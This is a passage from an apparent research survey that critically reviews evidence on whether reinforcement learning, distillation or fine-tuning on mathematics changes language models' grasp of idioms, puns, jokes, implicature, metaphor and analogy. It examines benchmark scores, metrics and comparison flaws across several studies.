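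MC-TACO is the least exposed to such problems because the model doesn't write an answer. The evaluation compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so a long-winded model loses no points. Gemma's fall from 76.5 to 68.1 is therefore the drop in the table most likely to be a real loss. However, the layout of the prompt and a general bias towards one option can also affect these probabilities, and a second study of the same Qwen model suggests that such effects are large.

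### The Transferability Index

That study is by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, who collected the mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues later used. They wanted a single number for how much of a model's improvement in mathematics carries over to other tasks. For a group of tests, they first average the relative gains:

gain = average of (score after − score before) / score before

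The Transferability Index then compares the gain outside mathematics with the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × (gain in the other group) / (gain in mathematics)

The index is positive if the other group improved on average and negative if it got worse. Huan and colleagues calculate one index for other kinds of reasoning, such as science and programming, and another for tasks they call "non-reasoning" (CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval).

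Their controlled comparison also began with Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning for 140 steps on about 47,000 problems, with no KL penalty. They trained two other copies to imitate Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to the same problems, one using solutions generated with thinking on and the other using solutions generated with thinking off.

| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT, teacher thinking | After SFT, teacher not thinking |
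|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Transferability Index | – | +29.3 | −41.2 | −250.2 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well to other domains, while supervised fine-tuning often causes forgetting. The signs of the index support this conclusion, but its size can mislead. After reinforcement learning, the relative gains were 182% on CoQA, 14% on HaluEval, 9% on MC-TACO and 1% on IFEval. Their average, about 52%, is divided by the 176% gain in mathematics to give the index of 29.3. CoQA supplies 88% of the total because its starting score was only 10, so even a small absolute gain is large in relative terms. Without CoQA, the index is still positive but drops to about 4.6.

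The index can also rank models in the wrong order. The copy that imitated a thinking teacher lost 65% on average across the four tests, and the copy that imitated a non-thinking teacher lost 45%. Because the index divides this loss by the gain in mathematics, a small gain makes the loss look larger. The first copy improved by 157% in mathematics and the second by only 18%, so the first has an index of −41 and the second −250, even though the first lost more on the four tests.

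Huan and colleagues calculated the same index for models that other developers had released. All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks. Of the six trained by reinforcement learning, only DAPO-Qwen-32B had a negative index (−6.8). But seven of the nine fine-tuned models had started from instruction-tuned versions, while all six reinforcement-learning models had started from base models. Starting from a model that already follows instructions leaves more room for the IFEval score to fall and less for it to rise. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of General-Reasoner, which both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on a mixture of subjects. The index was 38.9 after reinforcement learning and −56.6 after supervised fine-tuning.

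Huan and colleagues asked their models for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, then counted the words and word pieces in each reply that the starting model would have ranked differently. They found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after supervised fine-tuning. Many of the 158, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", belong to mathematical problem solving, which fits the theory that a model trained to imitate a teacher copies its habits of phrasing along with its solutions. The researchers' comparison of the models' internal representations fits the theory less well. On the non-reasoning tasks, the average shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation of the thinking teacher. Such similar shifts can hardly explain why one model averaged 53.2 on these tasks and the other 21.1.

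### Where the two studies disagree

Cheng and colleagues used the same problem set and Qwen starting model as Huan and colleagues, so their experiment is close to a repeat. CoQA and MC-TACO scores again rose after reinforcement learning. But IFEval fell by 6.6 points, where Huan and colleagues saw a rise of 0.8, and HaluEval fell by 6.7 points, where they saw a rise of 5.0. Cheng and colleagues also trained a Gemma model, which scored lower on three of the four tests afterward. The claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves general abilities therefore doesn't hold even for one model and one problem set.

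Part of the disagreement must come from how the researchers ran the tests. On MC-TACO, the same Qwen model scored 67.7 in one study and 50.0 in the other before either study trained it. That 17.7-point gap is larger than the 13.5-point gain that Cheng and colleagues measured after training. Training the model to imitate a thinking teacher lowered its MC-TACO score from 67.7 to 38.2 in one study and raised it from 50.0 to 66.7 in the other. The training runs also differed. Huan and colleagues' model reached 55.7 on AIME 2024 after 140 steps, and Cheng and colleagues' reached 33.1 after 200.

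The studies agree that reinforcement learning usually did less damage than supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. The direction of this difference seems reliable, but its size is doubtful because the worst scores after supervised fine-tuning are the ones that depend most on the form of the answer.

### Replaying general data

Phan and colleagues tested the replay of general data on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. They first trained it for 500 steps on about 70,000 problems in mathematics and in understanding images and charts. Its scores fell on two of nine benchmarks. On LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of a picture that a phrase describes, its score fell from 65.13 to 57.58, and on reading text in images it fell from 39.49 to 38.55. The other seven scores improved, including one on questions that blind people had asked about their photographs,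 which rose from 50.82 to 62.45.

The researchers then tried simple replay, mixing in general data drawn equally from each source. This brought the LISA score back to 65.18, almost exactly where it began. The added data included about 320,000 examples of matching phrases to regions of a picture, so the model was practising nearly the same skill that LISA tests. The data also included examples of reading text in images, but the score on that skill was 38.06, slightly lower than without replay. Replay also reduced the improvement in mathematics. On one visual mathematics test, the model scored 36.07 with replay and 40.74 without it.

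A refined version, called RECAP, did better on all three. It scored 67.24 on LISA, 39.72 on reading text and 40.83 on the mathematics test. RECAP adjusts how much each training objective counts as training proceeds:

weight of objective *k* = *K* · exp(*sₖ* / *T*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ* / *T*)

Here *K* is the number of objectives, *T* is a constant the researchers set to 5, and *sₖ* is higher when an objective's loss has recently been falling or has been unstable. An objective the model has already mastered, such as putting its answer in the right format, gradually loses influence.

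The adjustment was small late in training. Most losses had levelled off by then, and the instability term was about 0.3 for mathematical accuracy and about zero for format, so accuracy counted exp(0.3/5) = 1.06 times as much as format. The weights differed more at the start of training, when format was improving quickly. Even so, it would take repeated runs to be confident that the reweighting, and not chance, produced the last two points on LISA.

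The experiment suggests that replay can protect a skill if the added data exercise that skill. General data that contain no irony or idioms may not protect a model's understanding of either.

### The order of training

Developers often train on several kinds of checkable problem, and later training may undo a skill that an earlier stage built. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the small Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems from each domain. They trained on the domains separately, in sequence and mixed together.

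A model trained only on science scored 38.3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4, roughly the score expected from random guessing on questions with four options. Further training on logic or puzzles lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so the damage came from mathematics specifically, not from additional training in general. A model trained on mathematics first and then on science scored 40.8, higher than the model trained only on science.

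Longer sequences produced larger differences. The model averaged 56.3 across the three subjects when trained on science, then mathematics, then logic, and 70.0 when trained in the reverse order. Mixing all three from the start gave the best average, 71.9, and raised the logic score to 95.4, compared with 63.8 in the worst sequence. Mixing also gave the best average when puzzles replaced logic, though in both cases the mathematics score was two or three points lower than with mathematics training alone.

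Mathematics training changed puzzle scores little but science scores a great deal. This fits Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis, in which distant behaviours interfere less with each other. Answer format may also play a part. The starting model scored only about 10 on GPQA, well below chance, so some of the early gains must have come from learning to give answers that the scorer could read. Later mathematics training could have undone some of that learning.

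None of the four domains involves ordinary conversation, but the result still affects how to interpret a before-and-after comparison, because the same mathematics problems can help or harm a skill depending on when they are used in training. When RLVR is the final stage, no later training repairs any damage it does.

### From substitute tests to figurative language

Like Cheng and colleagues, the other three teams did not test metaphor, idiom or implicature. Their results show that training on mathematics alone can change how a model handles ordinary questions, and that reinforcement learning does not cause a general collapse in performance. Their relevance to figurative language depends on what each substitute test has in common with it.

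MC-TACO has the most obvious link to figurative language, through hyperbole. To tell that "the meeting lasted a century" is an exaggeration, a listener must know roughly how long meetings last. If Gemma really lost some of this knowledge, it should also get worse at recognizing such exaggerations. A steady MC-TACO score would be less informative, because a model can have the background knowledge and still take a speaker literally, as Tsvilodub and colleagues found with kettle prices.

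CoQA requires a model to keep track of a conversation, which is also necessary for understanding irony and indirect answers. But the answers to its questions are mostly in the passage, so a model could follow the pronouns correctly and still not understand jokes. HaluEval tests factual accuracy. IFEval rewards following instructions exactly as worded, so a model that became more literal might even improve on it while getting worse at working out what people mean.

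Kou and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing published checkpoints. The table gives the scores before and after reinforcement learning, without any reasoning trace. The first three models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The first three score columns show how often the model chose the implied reading, and the last shows its accuracy on indirect answers like "I wore gloves".

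| Model | "Some" as "not all" | "Or" as "not both" | "Good" as "not excellent", and similar | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, mathematics only | 75.6 → 78.2 | 74.7 → 77.8 | 39.5 → 38.9 | 67.0 → 67.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 → 43.6 | 7.1 → 7.1 | 32.9 → 31.8 | 66.7 → 65.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 → 41.0 | 7.1 → 8.1 | 32.9 → 7.1 | 66.7 → 66.0 |
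| OLMo-2-7B, after SFT and DPO | 37.2 → 24.4 | 19.2 → 16.2 | 32.9 → 34.4 | 70.5 → 70.5 |

Accuracy on indirect answers, which depend most on context, barely changed in any of the four models. Readings of single words were less stable. Open-Reasoner-Zero almost stopped interpreting "good" as "not excellent", although SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from the same base model, showed no such change. In OLMo-2, where reinforcement learning came after two other training stages, literal readings of "some" rose by 13 points. In OLMo-3, the reading of "some" also depended on which tasks the developers rewarded. The implied reading rose to 89.7% when they rewarded instruction following instead of mathematics, and to 94.9% when they rewarded a mixture of tasks.

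Kou and colleagues describe these comparisons as correlational, and the scores typically vary by two to four points between repeated runs. The results suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics can shift a model's default reading of particular words without harming its ability to work out an indirect answer. They don't show whether it affects the understanding of metaphor and idiom. Kou and colleagues used Fig-QA, a test of figurative language, to study thinking time but not to compare checkpoints. Huan and colleagues have published their trained models, so anyone could run Fig-QA or a similar test on copies of one model that differ only in how they learned the same mathematics.

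## Released models compared: idioms, puns, jokes and speakers' intentions

Most of the evidence on idioms, puns and jokes comes from models that companies have already released. Researchers give the same test to a reasoning model and to the model it was built from, or a close relative. This is cheap and lets them study far larger models than most research groups could train. But the two models usually differ in several ways, and the "reasoning training" that one of them received is often not reinforcement learning.

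### Idioms at five model sizes

Phelps and colleagues tested five distilled models from DeepSeek, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of R1, its large reasoning model. The three largest started from general-purpose models. The two smallest started from Qwen2.5-Math, which Qwen's developers made by further pretraining a general-purpose model on about a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

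The researchers used four collections of idioms. In FLUTE, the model judges whether a paraphrase of an idiomatic sentence is right. In the other three, it labels an expression as idiomatic or literal. SemEval covers noun compounds in English, Portuguese and Galician, and MAGPIE has 4,840 English sentences containing 1,134 expressions. DICE is the strictest test of context. In many collections, the literal uses have a different form ("spilled some beans" rather than "spilled the beans"), so a model can tell the two uses apart by form alone. DICE keeps the form the same in both uses and includes equal numbers of each.

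| Model | FLUTE | SemEval | MAGPIE | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, general | 0.849 | 0.458 | 0.430 | 0.366 |
| 1.5B, after mathematics | 0.551 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.482 |
| 1.5B, after distillation | 0.577 | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| 7B, general | 0.921 | 0.737 | 0.786 | 0.710 |
| 7B, after mathematics | 0.691 | 0.404 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| 7B, after distillation | 0.812 | 0.585 | 0.626 | 0.462 |
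| 14B, general | 0.924 | 0.586 | 0.823 | 0.800 |
| 14B, after distillation | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| 32B, general | 0.914 | 0.612 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| 32B, after distillation | 0.948 | 0.641 | 0.890 | 0.866 |
| 70B, general | 0.921 | 0.658 | 0.778 | 0.816 |
| 70B, after distillation | 0.947 | 0.628 | 0.873 | 0.857 |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On DICE, choosing labels by coin toss would score about 0.50, and always giving the same label would score 0.33. On MAGPIE, where about 70% of the sentences are idiomatic, a coin toss would score about 0.48.

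The general 7B model scored 0.786 on MAGPIE and 0.710 on DICE. After the mathematics stage, its scores fell to 0.482 and 0.507, which is about chance. Distillation then raised the MAGPIE score to 0.626, recovering a little under half of the loss, while the DICE score stayed near chance at 0.462. The 1.5B model's DICE score rose from 0.366 to 0.499, but this isn't evidence of better understanding, because the first score is close to what a model gets by always giving the same label and the last is about chance.

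The 7B model seems to have recovered some knowledge of idioms but not the ability to use context. As with the smallest model, adding definitions to the prompt raised its FLUTE score, to 0.864, but its DICE score stayed at 0.46.

Part of the collapse may come from how the researchers interpreted the answers. When a reply had no clear label, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer the intended one. The instruction, which Phelps and colleagues reprint, allowed GPT-4o to answer only with one of the labels. It would therefore have had to choose a label even if a mathematics model had started doing algebra and never answered the question.

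The 7B results show that continued pretraining on a very large amount of mathematical text can badly damage a small model's handling of idioms, and that distillation from a reasoning model repairs only some of the damage. The collapse is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because neither method rewards a model for its own correct answers.

The larger models were not put through the mathematics stage, and distillation helped them slightly, raising each one's average over the four tests by about 0.015 to 0.035. The 14B and 70B models lost a little on SemEval, but the results on that test were strange throughout, with the general 7B model beating every larger one.

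Even these small gains could come from thinking rather than distillation, since only the distilled models wrote a reasoning trace before answering. Longer traces were not associated with better answers, though. The correlation between trace length and correctness was −0.31 for the 70B model on FLUTE, and most of the other correlations were close to zero. The negative correlation doesn't show that thinking longer does harm, because difficult sentences may lead to longer traces.

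Three of the researchers also read a sample of the distilled models' answers, including 15 wrong ones per model from each of MAGPIE and DICE. For the three largest models, they judged 38 of the 90 "errors" to be defensible, because the answer key was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. For the two smallest, they found only one such case in 60. A strong model gets most of the clear cases right, so bad and ambiguous items make up a larger share of its errors than of the datasets as a whole.

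This matters when gains are as small as 0.02. If a model gets 12% of sentences wrong and 40% of those answers are defensible, nearly five percentage points of its error rate come from the answer key. The researchers did not check the starting models' errors in the same way, so a corrected key could widen or close the gap.

### Jokes in cartoon captions

Reasoning models explain jokes better than related non-reasoning models do. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumorBench, a test built from about 300 captioned cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest and a cartoon library. The model reads a description of the drawing and must explain the joke in under 200 words.

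In one cartoon, a politician stands at a podium in a forest while animals look on, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The researchers listed two elements that a correct explanation must include: people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and the word therefore has two meanings here. The test has 499 such elements in total. GPT-4o decides whether the tested model's explanations cover each one, and the score is the percentage covered.

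The researchers compared the grader with expert judgments on 300 explanations and found 92% agreement. The grader wrongly passed 14.8% of the explanations that the experts had failed and wrongly failed 6.5% of those they had passed. Narad and colleagues conclude that the grader is lenient and that HumorBench scores are upper bounds. But the experts had passed most of the explanations, so these rates work out at about 16 wrongly failed and 8 wrongly passed. When scores are around 80%, the grader probably lowers them slightly.

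R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with the same 671B architecture. Some of that 7.6-point difference could come from thinking before answering. Using the same weights, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.4% without thinking and 83.6% with a small thinking allowance. A larger allowance lowered Claude's score but generally helped Qwen Plus and OpenAI's reasoning models.

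Narad and colleagues also argue that progress in science and mathematics carries over to humor, because models that rank high on technical tests also rank high on HumorBench. The rank correlation was 0.74 with GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and 0.94 with a test of abstract puzzles, excluding models that OpenAI had tuned for it. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 would mean that the two rankings were identical except that two adjacent models had switched places. Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, so these correlations would appear even if technical training did nothing for humor.

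### R1-Zero and the question of what it was compared with

R1 is not a clean test of RLVR either, because DeepSeek also gave it supervised examples and some non-technical training. R1-Zero is much closer to one, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, mostly on problems with checkable answers, with no supervised fine-tuning first. If such training ruined a model's grasp of implied meaning, R1-Zero should be bad at explaining jokes.

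R1-Zero did well on Narad and colleagues' test. They give its score on the full test only in a chart, where it is clearly above V3 and nearly level with R1. On the 100 elements that models missed most often, R1-Zero and R1 both scored 51.2%, and V3 scored 39.6%. Only OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than R1-Zero on this subset.

Narad and colleagues describe V3 as R1-Zero's base, but DeepSeek released two versions of V3. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been through pretraining. The paper lists "DeepSeek-V3", the name of the chat version from December 2024, and nothing in its description suggests that the Base version was used. The chat version was trained from the same base as R1-Zero, with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the 11.6-point gap does not measure how R1-Zero's training changed its performance.

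A comparison with V3-Base might well show a larger gain, but much of the extra gain would come from learning to answer questions at all rather than from understanding humor better.

The grading also favored R1-Zero. The researchers graded the last 1,000 tokens of each model's output, which for R1-Zero included its reasoning trace, while V3 had to answer in about 200 words. They told GPT-4o not to penalize extra detail, so a trace that tried out four readings of a caption could earn credit for the right one even if the model had not settled on it. But R1 did just as well on the hard elements, and the researchers name only R1-Zero and one model other than R1 as having traces in their graded output. This is some evidence that the traces don't fully explain R1-Zero's results.

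That other model was Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which also beat the ordinary Phi-4. Narad and colleagues cite it as a second case of technical training that helps with humor. However, Microsoft first trained it to imitate reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, then added a short round of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its gain could come from distillation, reinforcement learning, thinking, or the greater length of the graded text.

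Still, a large loss of humor comprehension is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero's result, because the grading advantage would have to offset the loss and also add a dozen points. The result is consistent with either a small loss or a real gain.

### Puns, real and broken

One reasoning model did worse on puns than the model it was built from. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) asked seven models whether short texts contained a pun. Two of them were the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and the version of it that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Phelps and colleagues tested the same two models on idioms.

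Existing pun collections are old enough for models to have memorized them, so the researchers put together 128 new examples. They wrote some themselves and took others from memory or from websites, so the models may have seen a few before. One asks what the buffalo said to his son, and the answer is "Bison". The researchers also rewrote each pun as a similar text without one. With each model's best prompt, Llama had an F1 score of 83.6 on the new set and the distilled model 79.8. On PunEval, an older collection, the distilled model scored higher, with 88.3 to Llama's 87.2.

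The distilled model thinks before it answers, but Llama does so only if the prompt tells it to, so distillation may not be the cause of the lower score on fresh puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo also ran Llama with such a prompt, which allows a fairer comparison. The scores below are for the prompt that also asked for the two words behind the pun and their meanings. In JOKER, another collection, each non-pun differs from a real pun by one word.

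| Collection | Llama, answering directly | Llama, reasoning first | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh puns | 83.6 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| JOKER | 77.9 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| PunEval | 86.4 | 84.5 | 88.3 |

When Llama reasoned before answering, its score on the fresh puns fell by 5.3 points, which put it level with the distilled model. On the other two collections, the distilled model scored higher than Llama when both reasoned. With one other prompt, the distilled model scored 2.9 points below the reasoning Llama on the fresh puns, and with another it scored 1.7 points above. Even so, most of the distilled model's deficit seems to come from reasoning before answering rather than from losing a skill during distillation.

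The altered puns suggest why thinking might hurt. Zangari and Marcuzzo noticed that PunEval is full of stock phrases, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." In the test portion, 171 of the 173 texts with one of six common patterns were puns, so a model could do well by spotting the pattern. They built PunnyPattern, which has 600 puns and 600 non-puns with the same phrases. For instance, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but the same sentence ending in "chaotic" is not.

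Every model became much less precise on this set. The distilled model found 94.8% of the puns, but only 66.9% of the texts it called puns were puns, so it mislabeled roughly 280 of the 600 non-puns. Llama found 94.2% of the puns with 71.5% precision, and mislabeled fewer non-puns, about 225. Both models had learned to associate the phrases with joking.

A second set, PunBreak, contains 200 real puns and four ruined versions of each. The pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" depends on "drag on", and the researchers ruined it by replacing "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement. All the models were right about 80% of the time or more on unrelated random sentences, so they were not calling everything a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models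 silently repair the broken joke and report the repaired version.

Five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. The most common fault, a second meaning that the context did not support, appeared in 66 of GPT-4o's answers, 50 of R1's and 49 of Llama's. Many answers also relied on two words that do not sound alike, though R1 made this mistake less often than the other two.

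The models here found puns that did not exist, and more reasoning gives a model more chances to make this mistake. People usually fear the opposite error from training on mathematics, that a model will become too literal and miss real puns. A lower score on pun detection is therefore poor evidence of literal-mindedness unless the researchers also report which of these errors the model made.

### Explaining why a speaker chose those words

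*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of the same models, which avoids the sibling problem. Its test, AltPrag, covers why a speaker would choose one of two replies with much the same meaning. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could answer "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?", both of which mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one of the replies and when someone would prefer it.

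GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked the 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each item appeared twice, once with the replies in each order. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored the checkpoints' explanations out of ten and compared them in pairs. The table shows how often the later checkpoint's explanation won.

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT |
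|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

In these pairings, preference tuning helped every model, and supervised fine-tuning helped all but one. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already averaged about 6 out of 10, and most models scored 8 or higher after preference tuning.

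AltPrag does not test RLVR, because its checkpoints stop at preference tuning. Yu and colleagues call preference tuning a form of learning from human feedback, so their result is easy to misread as support for reinforcement learning in general, but in DPO no program checks the answers. Later checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 that went through RLVR are also public, so extending the experiment would be fairly easy. On a simpler test of indirect answers, Kou and colleagues found no change at the RLVR stage in OLMo-2-7B.

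The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the judge was a language model, GPT-4.1, and preference tuning teaches a model to write full, considerate answers that people and other models like. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's scores with those of human raters on 50 responses per stage. The judge was least reliable on the DPO checkpoints, which had the highest scores. Its correlation with human raters was 0.65 for those checkpoints, compared with about 0.85 for the base and SFT ones.

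The base models may also have understood more than their explanations showed. On a yes-or-no test of implicature, the three OLMo-2 base models were right 70.5% to 75.5% of the time. Later training could have improved the models' explanations more than their understanding.

R1-Zero explained more of the difficult jokes than the chat version of V3, even though only V3 had received the kind of training that raises scores on open-ended explanation. This makes R1-Zero's result somewhat more impressive than the comparison first suggests, although the greater length of its graded output makes it less so.

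### Metaphor

Comparisons on metaphor are less controlled. *MetaphorStar* (2026) reports that "reasoning" models and general models barely differed on multiple-choice questions about pictures with an implied message. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code transfers poorly to this kind of meaning. A comparison between groups of models from different companies is weak evidence for that. The groups could also have scored about the same because RLVR improved some models and harmed others, or because the reasoning models started out weaker. The two groups differed considerably on open-ended questions about the same kind of picture, so the multiple-choice format may have hidden a difference.

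Prompt format has a large effect on results for written metaphor too. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether instruction-tuned models could tell if one sentence follows from another when a metaphor is involved. Google's small Gemma-3 4B was right 47.0% of the time with a plain prompt, 86.1% when told to reason step by step, and 87.4% when the task was put as a question, with no reasoning. Its improvement therefore came mainly from a prompt it could follow rather than from reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, scored 93.5%, 95.4% and 93.8% with the same three prompts, so reasoning added less than two points.

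A model may also recognize a figurative meaning but fail to produce it. R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, tested 19 language models and translation systems on idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. One expression literally means "cut from a tree" and describes a person with no family. The models translated some items into English and, in a separate task, chose between a literal and a figurative translation. Success at choosing did not reliably go with success at translating. If RLVR affected only one of these abilities, a study that measured only the other would miss the effect.

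*M³R-Bench* (2026), which combines images and text, requires a model to identify the metaphor, name the thing described and the thing it is compared to, and point to evidence. This tests more than labelling, since a model could correctly label "her lawyer is a shark" a metaphor and still misunderstand what it says about the lawyer. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) treats it as an open question whether models that succeed at metaphor tasks understand the metaphors or rely on shallow cues. None of these results isolates the effect of RLVR on metaphor. That would require running a test like M³R-Bench on checkpoints from just before and just after RLVR.

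### Why idioms and jokes give different results

Model size and an extra stage of mathematical training could explain most of the difference between the idiom and joke results, so these results don't establish that reasoning training harms idioms and helps humor. Idiom scores fell steeply in small models, such as the 7B, after training on a trillion tokens of mathematical text. Joke scores rose in much larger models, such as R1, that had not gone through that stage. Distilled models of 14B and above also improved slightly on idioms.

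Size matters partly because larger models know more. Reasoning can connect facts a model has, but it can't supply the meaning of an idiom the model never learned or has lost. In Phelps and colleagues' sample, the small distilled models often reasoned from a wrong definition. Narad and colleagues likewise conclude that extra thinking helps with a joke only if the model has the relevant background knowledge.

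The scoring rules also differ, which favors reasoning models on jokes. HumorBench gives credit for each required element and deducts nothing for wrong ideas in the same answer. A test that requires a single label, such as "idiomatic" or "pun", penalizes a model whose reasoning leads it to the wrong one.

Suppose, for example, that thinking raises a model's chance of finding an intended second meaning from 70% to 80%, but also raises its chance of seeing one where none exists from 20% to 40%. The same change would raise its score by ten points on a test like HumorBench, which contains only real jokes, but lower its accuracy from 75% to 70% on a test that is half puns and half non-puns.

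This would explain R1's good results on cartoons and the distilled Llama's false alarms on PunnyPattern, but it is still a guess, because no model in these studies was given both tests before and after RLVR. DeepSeek has released the weights of V3-Base and R1-Zero, so researchers could test both on DICE, PunBreak and HumorBench. They would need to prompt V3-Base to reason first and grade only the final answers. If R1-Zero then explained more jokes but also accepted more broken puns, the scoring rules would be the likely explanation. If it also did worse on DICE, by interpreting idioms literally where the context required the figurative sense, that would be much better evidence of harm than anything in the 7B results.

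## Released models compared: analogy

Analogies are much easier than idioms or jokes to turn into puzzles with one correct answer. Reasoning models do well on many of these puzzles. How well these results predict a model's understanding of metaphor depends on how much solving analogies has in common with understanding metaphors.

### Structure mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that an analogy carries relations, but not most surface features, from a familiar domain (the base) to a less familiar one (the target). Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, give the example of a student who hears that current in a circuit is like water flowing through a pipe. To use the comparison, the student must match the parts of the two systems.

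| Water system | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Pump | Battery |
| Pipe | Wire |
| Difference in pressure | Voltage |
| Rate of flow | Current |
| Narrow stretch of pipe | Resistor |

The paired items look nothing alike, but the relations between them match. A higher voltage pushes more charge through the wire, just as a bigger difference in pressure pushes more water through the pipe. The student can then infer a relation that nobody has mentioned: a resistor should reduce the current, because a narrow stretch of pipe reduces the flow. The wetness of water has no counterpart in the circuit, so the mapping leaves it out. A student who takes the mapping too far might wrongly expect charge to pour out of a cut wire, as water does from a cut pipe.

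Some metaphors work in a similar way. In "my job is a jail", the employer corresponds to the jailer and the worker to the prisoner, and in both pairs the first keeps the second in a place they want to leave. But jailers also watch prisoners and feed them, and every day in jail is the same. The sentence doesn't specify which of these relations the speaker means, so the listener has to work out what the speaker is probably complaining about. Structure mapping therefore explains only part of how people understand a metaphor. Listeners may not need it at all for a familiar metaphor, if they already know "jail" as a word for anywhere that is hard to leave.

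Analogies also differ in how far apart their two domains are. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that people generally find near analogies, which connect similar domains, easier than far ones. Metaphors like the jail one are far analogies.

### Matrix puzzles

*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 on a text version of Raven's progressive matrices, a nonverbal IQ test. Each puzzle is a grid of panels with the last one missing, and the model chooses it from eight options. The text version uses numbers for attributes such as shape, size and color. The following grid comes from I-RAVEN, a standard set of these puzzles.

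| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 5, 5 | 6, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |
| Second | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Third | 6, 1, 7 | 4, 1, 7 | ? |

The first number takes the values 3, 4 and 6 once in each row, which leaves 3 as the missing one. The other two numbers stay the same within each row, so the answer is 3, 1, 7. In other puzzles a number rises or falls steadily, or the last value is the sum or difference of the earlier ones. I-RAVEN-X is a harder set with ten panels per row and values up to 1,000.

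The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved. The scores for the ordinary models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, come from an earlier study. Its researchers either asked about each puzzle seven times and combined the answers, or split the puzzle by attribute and used 21 prompts.

| Model | Prompts per puzzle | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 93.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
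| Llama-3 70B | 7 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| R1 | 1 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 70B distilled from R1 | 1 | 78.4 | 72.0 |

On the harder set, o3-mini and R1 beat the ordinary models by about 4 to 9 points. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because neither o3-mini nor R1 was built from GPT-4 or Llama-3. The ordinary models also answered in about 21 tokens, while o3-mini averaged more than 5,000. The distilled Llama scored slightly lower on both sets than Llama-3 70B, its closest match among the ordinary models. That match is imperfect too, since DeepSeek started from a later version of Llama, and Llama-3 70B had seven attempts and a worked example.

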